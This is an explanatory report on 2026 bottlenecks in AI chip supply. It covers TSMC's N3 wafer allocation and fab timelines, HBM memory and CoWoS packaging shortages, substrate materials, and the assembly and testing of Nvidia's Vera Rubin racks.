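TSMC could also have let prices rise until demand fell to match supply, but Wei told investors that it would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that. He also said he envied the memory makers' gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent. A moderate increase would do little to reduce demand from AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, of which only $7.0 billion went to logic, so doubling the price of wafers would have raised the total by 13 percent. TSMC therefore has to decide who gets the wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, it has given AI customers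 clear priority over consumer electronics.

### Why a new fab takes years

A chipmaker building a fab first needs permits and land with enough water and electricity. Contractors then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, a hall with a floor that hardly vibrates and air filtered to remove dust, since a speck too small to see can ruin a die. Next, engineers install hundreds of machines and connect them to power, gases and chemicals. During qualification, they run test wafers until the results match those of an existing fab, and customers check that chips from the new lines work as well as those from existing lines. In the last stage, the ramp, the fab starts more wafers each month while its engineers find and remove the causes of defects.

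A shortage of cleanroom space is limiting N3 capacity in 2026. Chiam and colleagues found that TSMC had no room for enough new machines, and they expected the shortage to last two years. Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs. They expected N3 to run at over 100 percent of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some processing steps to other fabs.

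Chipmaking tools may be the next constraint. In July TSMC told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance. By October its finance chief, Wendell Huang, was describing tool supply as tight, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*.

Introducing a new process node takes longer still. TSMC estimates five to seven years to develop the node, build the capacity and reach high volume. Its example is A14, which follows N2 and should enter volume production in 2028. Customers have to be involved for much of that time because they design their chips for a process that is still in development.

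Copying an existing node is faster, but how much faster depends on the location. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later. In October 2026 it announced an additional N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. Tainan already has N3 fabs, with experienced staff and suppliers nearby, and TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement.

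TSMC could have started earlier. Its spending on capital equipment and buildings fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, and did not pass the 2022 level until 2025. Chiam and colleagues write that the company was "caught flat-footed". That is right in hindsight, but in 2023 phone and PC sales were weak and N3 had just had its difficult start. An empty fab is expensive because its owner has already paid for the machines. TSMC was also used to much slower growth. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean report on the October call, its capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year; at 7 percent, capacity takes ten years to double.

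### What TSMC is adding

In January TSMC planned capital spending of $52 to $56 billion for 2026. In July it raised the plan to between $60 and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent, or roughly $42 to $51 billion, for advanced process nodes. In October it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 percent but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Spending more would not have produced more wafers this year. On average, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect TSMC to spend $75 billion in 2027, 张 reports.

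TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction. Over the next few years it plans 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan, and another five or six abroad.

TSMC does not normally expand a node once it has reached its planned capacity, as TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) explains. It has made an exception for N3, with four more fabs:

| N3 fab | Volume production expected |
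|---|---|
| Tainan, first additional fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC has finished the Arizona building and is now moving in the machines, slightly earlier than planned. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total commitment there to $265 billion. Wei would not give a timetable and said the timing would depend on the market. The new money is for packaging and for logic at N2 and beyond, so it will add little N3 capacity.

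Converting existing equipment is quicker than building new fabs. TSMC is adapting N5 equipment in Taiwan to make N3 wafers, and it also shifts work between N7, N5 and N3 depending on where it has capacity. But Blackwell needs N5, and in March Chiam and colleagues still expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin systems in 2026. Converting N5 equipment too early would therefore reduce the supply of Blackwell to increase that of another accelerator.

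TSMC's wafer revenue has shifted toward its newer processes. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N5's share fell from 33 to 28 percent, while N3's rose from 30 to 33 percent and N2's from 3 to 8 percent. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reports. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai's account of the same call is more cautious. It reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their orders. Neither report suggests that the shortage will end in 2027. TSMC has a commercial interest in talking up demand, but it is also investing tens of billions of dollars to meet it, and it sends its own teams to check that customers' data centres are being built. On 23 November, when investors were worried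 about AI spending, DIGITIMES reported that TSMC's advanced capacity was still short of demand.

### Taking wafers from smartphones

Until the new fabs open, the main way to get more accelerators out of N3 is to make fewer other chips on it, and smartphone chips are the obvious ones to cut. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of these, about 109,000, would be enough for roughly 700,000 additional Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, given enough HBM and packaging. At 72 to a rack, the Rubin GPUs would fill about 9,700 racks and need roughly a gigawatt of IT power or more. Shifting 5 percent of the phone wafers would yield only about 100,000 Rubin GPUs.

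These wafers could arrive within months because the fab, the machines and the process already exist. Phone makers may also give some of them up willingly. Higher memory prices have made phones more expensive to make, and in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that forecasts for phone sales would be cut from slight growth to a fall of more than 10 percent. But TSMC's smartphone revenue has not collapsed. It fell 4 percent in the second quarter and rose 10 percent in the third. Some phone makers are moving to N2, which frees N3 wafers even if they sell as many phones as before.

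AI companies can take over other customers' N3 wafers only once. If N3 output in 2026 is indexed to 100, AI gets 59 and everyone else gets 41. If output then grows by a fifth in 2027, a rate assumed here for illustration, AI's 86 percent share would be 103 and everyone else would get 17. AI's supply would rise by 44, with 20 coming from new capacity and 24 from wafers that had gone to other customers. After that there would be little left to take, and AI's supply of N3 could grow hardly any faster than TSMC's total N3 output.

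Accelerator designers could then move to N2, as AMD is doing with part of its next chip, but they would again compete with phone makers for wafers.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC at the leading edge, but they are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity for N5-class and newer chips. If all other manufacturers together have about a tenth and double it, total capacity rises by only about 10 percent.

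In July 2025 Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract, which turned out to be for Tesla's AI6 chip. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is using both Samsung and TSMC for AI5 and AI6, and that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Intel has strong support from the US government, but it has mostly used 18A, its most advanced process in production, for its own processors. It also buys N3 wafers from TSMC for some of its laptop and desktop chips, so it competes with AI companies for them.

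Neither Samsung nor Intel publishes detailed yields, and the public evidence is not very encouraging. Qualcomm moved its best phone chip from Samsung to TSMC in 2022, after widespread reports of low yields and high power use. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said 18A yields were good enough to supply its products but not yet good enough for the profit margins it wanted. Both companies may have improved since.

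A mediocre yield on phone chips can mean a very low one on accelerators. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, three times the rate in the earlier example, the formula gives a yield of 74 percent for a 100-square-millimetre phone chip but 8 percent for the accelerator die. Spare parts would raise the accelerator yield to about 36 percent under the same assumption as before, half of what the better foundry gets. A good phone or laptop chip from Samsung or Intel is therefore weak evidence that they could make Rubin.

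Switching also takes a long time. Each foundry has its own rules for drawing transistors and wires, so a customer has to redo the physical layout, make test chips and tape out again. Wei said in July that choosing a process and bringing it to volume takes about five years. He has reason to discourage customers from leaving, and a customer who adopts a process already in production should need less time. But newcomers such as Terafab, the fab project of Tesla and SpaceX, would face an even longer wait.

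Over the next two years, Samsung and Intel can probably help most by making smaller chips, such as the processors and network chips that go into AI systems. Moving these orders away from TSMC would leave more N3 wafers for the large accelerator dies, which are the hardest to make elsewhere.

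## Memory and packaging: joining the chip to its data

Even a good accelerator die can do very little without external memory. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of shared fast memory on the chip, one ten-thousandth of what a trillion-parameter model needs at four bits per parameter. The rest of the model must be stored outside the die, in HBM, and in late 2026 memory makers cannot supply nearly as much HBM as customers ask for.

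### Why the arithmetic units wait

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but its HBM delivers only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do about 590 operations on every byte it fetches. When a model writes an answer for a single user, each 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The arithmetic units then work about 0.3 percent of the time.

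Operators get around this by serving many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, so about 300 simultaneous requests could in principle keep an H100 busy. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which it must reread for every new token. Users cannot share these records, which grow with the length of the conversation. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the open model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing an answer as when reading the prompt.

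Chip designers have widened the gap by adding arithmetic faster than memory. Between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and the GB200, arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM rose about 34-fold, according to Li and colleagues. A company that runs short of memory can buy more accelerators, but then it also pays for arithmetic units it can't keep busy. The Microsoft researchers propose connecting several accelerators to a shared pool of cheaper memory, which halved the number of GPUs needed in their simulations. Nobody has yet shown this working at the scale of a large data centre, and the cheaper memory is also scarce in 2026.

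### How a stack works

HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the same kind of memory that a laptop uses. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each memory die and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It grinds the dies thinner than a human hair and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, which handles the traffic to the accelerator. SK hynix solders the whole stack together and fills the gaps with a liquid compound. Samsung and Micron press the dies together with a film between them.

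This arrangement allows a very wide connection. The bandwidth of a stack in bytes per second is:

bandwidth = number of data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

| Memory | Data wires | Speed per wire | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 module, as in a PC | 64 | 6.4 Gb/s | 51 GB/s |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 GB/s |
| HBM4 stack, official standard | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |
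| HBM4 stack, Nvidia's target | 2,048 | about 11 Gb/s | about 2,800 GB/s |

*HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026) gives specifications showing that standard HBM4 carries more data than HBM3E even with slower wires, because it has twice as many. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Nvidia was also targeting faster wires, but that memory makers were struggling to reach 11 gigabits per second at acceptable yields.

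### Side by side on an interposer

The wires on an ordinary circuit board are far too thick for thousands of connections to fit between two neighbouring chips. TSMC therefore places the accelerator die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Data has to travel only a few millimetres, which also saves power. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", and the work follows that order:

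1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, which have wiring and vertical copper connections but usually no transistors.
2. Machines place tested accelerator dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and bond them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into units.
4. Each unit goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the fine connections out to a spacing that a normal circuit board can handle.

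Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between the start of packaging and the sale of the accelerator.

CoWoS-S is the version with a full silicon interposer. For Blackwell, which joins two large compute dies, TSMC uses CoWoS-L. Its densest connections run through small silicon bridges inside a resin layer, which allows larger packages but is harder to make. Early yields were poor, but Nvidia changed a mask in its Blackwell design, and yields had improved by late 2024. Epoch AI puts the price of CoWoS-L at about $17,000 per packaging wafer, compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S.

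### How one bad part wastes the rest

After bonding, TSMC cannot practically take a package apart and reuse the pieces. If one HBM stack fails, the accelerator die and all the other stacks usually go to waste with it. Suppose that a package has n parts and that each has a probability p of working after assembly, independently of the others. Then:

package yield = pⁿ

Nvidia's Rubin has two large compute dies and eight HBM stacks, so n is 10, not counting the smaller dies. If each part has a 99 percent success rate, the package yield is 90 percent. At 98 percent it falls to 82 percent, and at 95 percent to 60 percent. A ten-part package needs a success rate of about 99.5 percent per part to reach a 95 percent yield, the lower end of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S.

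Manufacturers test the dies and stacks before assembly for this reason. If they used untested dies at the 71 percent yield from the earlier wafer example, only about half of Rubin packages would get two good compute dies. Packages can still fail after testing, because heat and pressure during assembly can crack a die or break a connection.

The same multiplication applies inside each HBM stack. If every added layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, an 8-layer stack has a yield of 92 percent, a 12-layer stack 89 percent and a 16-layer stack 85 percent.

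Memory accounts for most of the money lost when a package fails. In 2025 the four large US designers spent $4.50 on HBM for every dollar they spent on logic. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, they would have thrown away roughly $1.6 billion of HBM that year.

### What the four designers buy

These spending figures come from the data on chip components that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

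| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× |
| Other parts of the chip package and board | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9× |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4× |

HBM accounted for almost $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Its share of the total rose from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, mainly because each accelerator now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100.

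The four designers bought about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 66 percent the year before. Chinese companies had been large buyers, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to them in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls took effect. Chinese purchases then fell sharply, and the US designers' share reached 97 percent by the last quarter of 2025. Their share of CoWoS fell from nearly all of TSMC's output at the start of 2025 to between 80 and 85 percent later in the year.

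None of the companies publishes these quantities, so Epoch AI estimates them. It starts with the number of accelerators sold, which it infers partly from revenue, and adds those made but not yet sold. It multiplies these numbers by the silicon, memory and packaging in each accelerator model, allows for faulty parts, and dates the result eight to ten weeks earlier, when the factories used the components. Then it compares this demand with the total supply. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. For HBM, it uses the size of the market in dollars, so the HBM shares are shares of spending, not gigabytes.

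The annual shares look fairly reliable. Epoch AI attributes 69 percent of HBM spending in 2025 to Nvidia, and TrendForce independently arrived at 68 percent. The quarterly figures are much less certain because they depend on guesses about when companies built up their stocks. Epoch AI also leaves out unsold stock at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their purchases. The data excludes other accelerator designers, such as Microsoft and Meta, as well as the networking and cooling equipment around the chips. It also ends in 2025, before HBM4 went into mass production and before most of the 2026 rise in memory prices.

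### What HBM takes from phones and PCs

Memory makers use the same kind of factory for HBM and ordinary DRAM, so a wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. The ratio is approaching four with HBM4. HBM needs more capacity because its dies are larger, partly to fit the vertical wires, and more of them are lost in stacking.

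If a gigabyte of HBM4 takes four times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of ordinary memory, a 36-gigabyte stack displaces 144 gigabytes of it. A Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has about 20,700 gigabytes of HBM4, which displaces about 83,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The rack also has 36 Vera processors, each with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as the previous generation. That adds about 55,000 gigabytes. One rack therefore takes as much DRAM capacity as about 17,000 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

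Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it would take up 22 to 28 percent of DRAM wafers.

Weak phone and PC sales would free up only limited capacity for HBM. In one scenario, shipments of consumer devices fall by a quarter, which releases memory equal in bits to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM, enough for 20 to 27 percent of demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent, and thought the memory makers had already planned for it.

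Buyers of ordinary memory are paying more because of the shortage. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by a high-twenties percentage in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as in the second, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the company's October call. Together, the two increases amount to more than 60 percent, though part of this comes from selling more HBM4, which costs more than older HBM. The company expects PC and phone shipments to decline because of high memory prices and shortages. According to 张, TSMC also told investors in October that expensive components were hurting consumer markets.

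Servers are getting more of the ordinary memory that remains. SK hynix shipped over 40 percent more DDR5 for servers in the third quarter than in the second, while its total DRAM shipments grew by about 10 percent. AI data centres account for part of the increase in server memory, and many companies are also replacing old servers.

High prices for ordinary DRAM make HBM less attractive to produce. If HBM uses four times as much wafer capacity per bit, it has to sell for four times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and the maker still has to pay for stacking and testing. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, because HBM prices were fixed in contracts while ordinary DRAM prices soared. They argued that customers would have to pay more for additional HBM.

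The evidence since then mostly supports them. In July, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) described HBM as the high-margin product Korean makers were turning to as DRAM price rises slowed. But in October SK hynix's finance chief said that the new HBM prices for 2027 would significantly narrow the profitability gap with ordinary DRAM, which suggests that ordinary DRAM was still more profitable. The makers are under little financial pressure to choose between the two, since SK hynix's operating margin reached 80 percent in the third quarter.

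### HBM4 in late 2026

SK hynix began mass-producing and shipping HBM4 in the third quarter and expects it to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung is further along. HBM4 already made up about 60 percent of its HBM sales in the third quarter, and the company plans to start mass production of the next version, HBM4E, in the first half of 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Micron is behind both. Nvidia approved all three as HBM4 suppliers in June, but Sean notes that HBM3E still accounted for most of Micron's HBM shipments in its 2026 financial year.

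Samsung has recovered quickly. Early estimates collected by Cortex Advisory (2026) in July put SK hynix's share of HBM4 orders for Rubin at 60 to 70 percent and Samsung's at only 20 to 30 percent. By October the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in quarterly HBM revenue, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The estimates can both be right because Bernstein's covers all HBM and all customers.

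Yields have improved too, but they are hard to compare. Samsung's HBM4 yield was reportedly close to 80 percent in August (Wang, 2026, *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*). SK hynix says its yield is above plan and that it has raised its target, but it gives no number. Makers can also measure yield for the memory dies alone, the stacking alone, or the whole process, and the results can differ by ten percentage points or more.

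Buyers have already claimed the 2027 supply. Samsung says it has sold all its HBM for the year and that customers keep asking for more. SK hynix has agreed volumes and prices with its main customers, and calls its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" until 2029. However, that claim includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need.

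SK hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full output by the end of 2026. In the first half of 2027, it plans to install more HBM4 packaging and testing equipment at a nearby site, which could eventually handle over 20,000 more wafers a month, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*. But Samsung expects memory to stay scarce in 2028, partly because HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and more metal layers, so each bit of HBM will displace even more ordinary memory.

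### Making the same memory go further

Nvidia is trying to build more accelerators from the memory it can get. In August it reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of 8-layer stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Both companies aim to ship these stacks in volume from the second quarter of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, Nvidia has also tested versions of Rubin Ultra, its next GPU, with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory.

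A shorter stack has the same number of data wires as a tall one, so it can deliver the same bandwidth. Suppose that Nvidia has 9,600 good memory dies of 3 gigabytes each and puts eight stacks on every GPU:

| | 12-layer stacks | 8-layer stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks, each with a base die | 800 | 1,200 |
| GPUs | 100 | 150 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Total memory | 28,800 GB | 28,800 GB |
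| GPUs needed to hold a 500 GB model | 2 | 3 |
| Copies of the model | 50 | 50 |

With shorter stacks, Nvidia can sell 50 percent more GPUs, but its customers cannot run any more copies of the model. Each copy gets 50 percent more bandwidth and arithmetic, so it can answer faster or serve more users until memory for their conversations runs out. Nvidia also needs 50 percent more compute dies, base dies and packaging, so it saves memory but uses more N3 wafers, which are also scarce.

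SK hynix told investors that the change would not reduce demand for its products, because customers would need more stacks and each HBM4E memory die holds more data. With 4-gigabyte dies, for example, an 8-layer stack holds 32 gigabytes, only 11 percent less than a 12-layer stack of today's 3-gigabyte dies.

### Why CoWoS eased, and what can replace it

CoWoS was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC relieved it by adding capacity. According to estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's monthly capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. This was much quicker than adding N3 capacity, because an interposer's wiring is far coarser than a chip's and TSMC can make it without EUV machines. TSMC can also reuse existing buildings. In 2024 it bought a display factory in Tainan from the Taiwanese company Innolux to convert for packaging.

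Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, while Cortex Advisory cites a TrendForce estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20 percent early in the year to about 10 percent by the end. CoWoS is therefore easier to get but still in short supply. TSMC has little reason to close the gap completely, because extra packaging lines would have no dies to package while N3 is short, as Chiam and colleagues point out.

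Chip designers can also take some packaging work elsewhere. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor can do CoWoS-type assembly, and Nvidia turned to Amkor for H200s intended for China. Intel offers its own method, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two chips meet. It needs no large interposer, so wafer size matters less. Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. However, designers have to plan the package around EMIB early, and the bridges make the substrate harder to manufacture.

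Larger packages are a reason to move from round wafers to rectangular panels. TSMC already mass-produces packages with about five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is working on versions with 9 and 14 times that area, 张 reports. If the interposers are square, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for 12 of the 5-times size but only 3 of the 14-times size, leaving about half the wafer unused. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, a common industry size, has 3.7 times the area of the wafer and room for 16 of the 14-times size. TSMC is developing a panel-based method, CoPoS, to keep the cost of very large packages down. It first has to keep such a large panel flat and its wiring accurate from edge to edge.

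### Substrates and glass cloth

All these methods need a substrate, and large packages need high-quality ones. Manufacturers build a substrate around a core of woven glass cloth and resin, then add layers of copper and insulating film on both sides. The film is usually ABF, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of it.

The glass cloth limits how much the substrate expands when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and an ordinary circuit board by about 15. If a package 100 millimetres wide heats up by 200 degrees during soldering, the silicon grows by 0.06 millimetres and an ordinary board by 0.3. At each edge, the two would be out of line by 0.12 millimetres, about the distance between neighbouring solder bumps. This mismatch can warp the package or break its connections. Substrate makers therefore use a low-expansion cloth, often called T-glass,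 and another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of it. Customers were already reporting shortages in 2025, and Nittobo planned its main capacity expansion for 2027.

A missing substrate can hold up a package just as a missing HBM stack can. In November, Korean media discussed both as possible causes of a reported delay in large shipments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to the first half of 2027 (이, 2026, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*). The bank Nomura then cut its forecast for 2026 Rubin chip supply by 19 percent, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*). Nomura said supplies of HBM, advanced packaging, circuit boards and substrates were still tight, and it expects customers to receive many of the delayed systems in 2027. Nvidia says the first Vera Rubin racks have already shipped.

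## Racks, networks and cooling: turning chips into one machine

A Vera Rubin rack has about a million components, including GPUs, connectors, capacitors and cooling parts, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*. Contract manufacturers have to make all of these work together, and with Blackwell, the previous generation, this took months longer than planned.

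### Why the rack became the unit of design

Until 2024 the standard Nvidia AI server was a box with eight GPUs. Data moved much faster inside the box than between boxes. Many of the largest models no longer fit that arrangement well because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every GPU constantly exchanges data with all the others.

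Nvidia therefore extended its fast links, called NVLink, to a whole rack. A Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the other GPUs in its rack but only 0.2 to GPUs in other racks. At those rates, a gigabyte takes about 0.6 milliseconds to reach a GPU in the same rack and 5 milliseconds to reach one in another rack.

Nvidia says the 72 GPUs operate as "one rack-scale accelerator", which is nearly right. Their combined HBM can hold a model with ten trillion four-bit parameters and still leave plenty of room for users' conversations. But a GPU can read its own memory at up to 22 terabytes a second, 12 times as fast as it can receive data from the rest of the rack, so engineers still have to plan where each part of the model goes.

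The links inside the rack are copper, mainly to save power. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. An 800-gigabit-per-second transceiver uses 16 to 17 watts, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Each Rubin GPU would need 18 of them for its NVLink traffic, plus another 18 at the switches. Together they would use about 590 watts per GPU and 43 kilowatts per rack, roughly a fifth of the rack's power.

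Copper avoids this, but at these speeds the signal fades within a metre or two, so the GPUs have to sit close together. That concentrates their heat in one cabinet and makes liquid cooling necessary.

### Nvidia's racks beside Google's and Amazon's

| | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Ordinary processors | 36 | 36 |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, both directions together | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
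| Pairs of copper wires at the back | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Rack power | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |
| Share of compute-tray cooling done by liquid | 85% | 100% |
| Time to assemble a compute tray | 1.5–2 hours | about 5 minutes |

The bandwidth figures come from Nvidia, and most of the others come from Chu and colleagues. A Blackwell rack weighs about 3,000 pounds (1.4 tonnes), according to TechPowerUp.

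Nvidia doubled the bandwidth with the same number of wires by sending signals both ways along each pair at the same time. The chip at each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives. Other companies do this over a few millimetres, but Nvidia does it over a metre or more, where a small timing error can break the link. Adding wires instead would have meant using about 10,000 pairs, and Chu and colleagues report that the 5,000 pairs in Blackwell had already caused reliability problems.

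Google was building rack-scale systems before Nvidia, and it connects its chips differently. Its seventh-generation TPUs come 64 to a rack, and each chip links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The links are copper inside the rack and optical between racks, and up to 9,216 chips in 144 racks can work as one system. The full system draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 69 kilowatts per rack, which is around a third of what a Vera Rubin rack draws. In a grid, data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips, which makes the design less suitable for traffic between all chips at once.

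Amazon's Trainium3 is closer to Nvidia's design, with switches that join 144 chips across two racks.

### From bare board to tested rack

At the board factory, machines print solder onto circuit boards, place the chips and smaller components on them, and heat the boards until the solder melts. Foxconn and Wistron make most of the main boards for Blackwell and Rubin. For Rubin, they also attach the cold plates at this stage. These are metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips.

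The compute trays come next. Each is a flat drawer with four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Workers assembling a Blackwell tray have to thread delicate cables through a crowded metal case, and one scratch can ruin a connection. Chu and colleagues call these cables the major point of failure in assembly. Nvidia removed them from the Vera Rubin tray, where the modules plug into a circuit board across the middle. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are the only manufacturers that can automate this step. Smaller companies can buy finished trays from them or assemble their own by hand.

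Removing the cables made the circuit boards harder to produce. Signals now travel through about half a metre of board, where they fade faster than in a cable, so the boards need smoother copper and better glass cloth. Chu and colleagues estimate that a Vera Rubin rack uses 2.3 times as much high-grade board as a Blackwell rack. Nvidia first chose quartz cloth for the longest signal paths, which costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is difficult to process. In February the company was considering a return to glass.

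Large cloud companies often want their own network card, power module or management module in the tray. They could redesign much of the front half of the tray in Blackwell, but in Vera Rubin their modules have to match the size and shape of Nvidia's, so several companies have had to redesign theirs.

To build the rack, workers fit the frame with power bars, coolant pipes and the cable backplane, a set of cartridges that hold the copper wires. Then they slide in 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, whose connectors join the backplane at the rear, out of sight. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs uses 72 pairs of wires, for a total of 5,184 pairs. If each pair has a 99.99 percent chance of working, the chance that every pair works is only 60 percent. Raising that to 95 percent requires 99.999 percent per pair. A faulty rack can be repaired, unlike a faulty chip package, but someone first has to find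 the bad connection.

Celestica does comparable work for Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño.

The finished rack then needs a leak test. Technicians typically fill the coolant loop with pressurised gas and watch for a drop in pressure before they add any liquid. Vera Rubin's loop should run at up to 5 bar, and its parts have to withstand at least 15 bar without bursting.

During burn-in, the manufacturer runs the whole rack at full load for hours or days, because weak parts tend to fail early, so the factory needs a data centre's power and cooling. If a factory ships 100 Vera Rubin racks a week and tests each for two days, it has about 29 on test at any time, drawing nearly 6 megawatts. After the test, workers drain the coolant and pack the rack. At the data centre, another crew connects it and tests it again.

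### What delayed Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell's first delay came from the chip. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report by The Information that a design flaw would delay the chips by three months or more, with no large shipments before early 2025.

By the end of 2024 the racks were the problem. Nvidia reportedly had to change the design of the 72-GPU version several times because it overheated, and the 36-GPU version had similar trouble. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Information that "engineering iterations are normal and expected", Data Center Dynamics reported. In January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were reportedly cutting their orders after the first racks overheated and had faulty connections between chips, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025).

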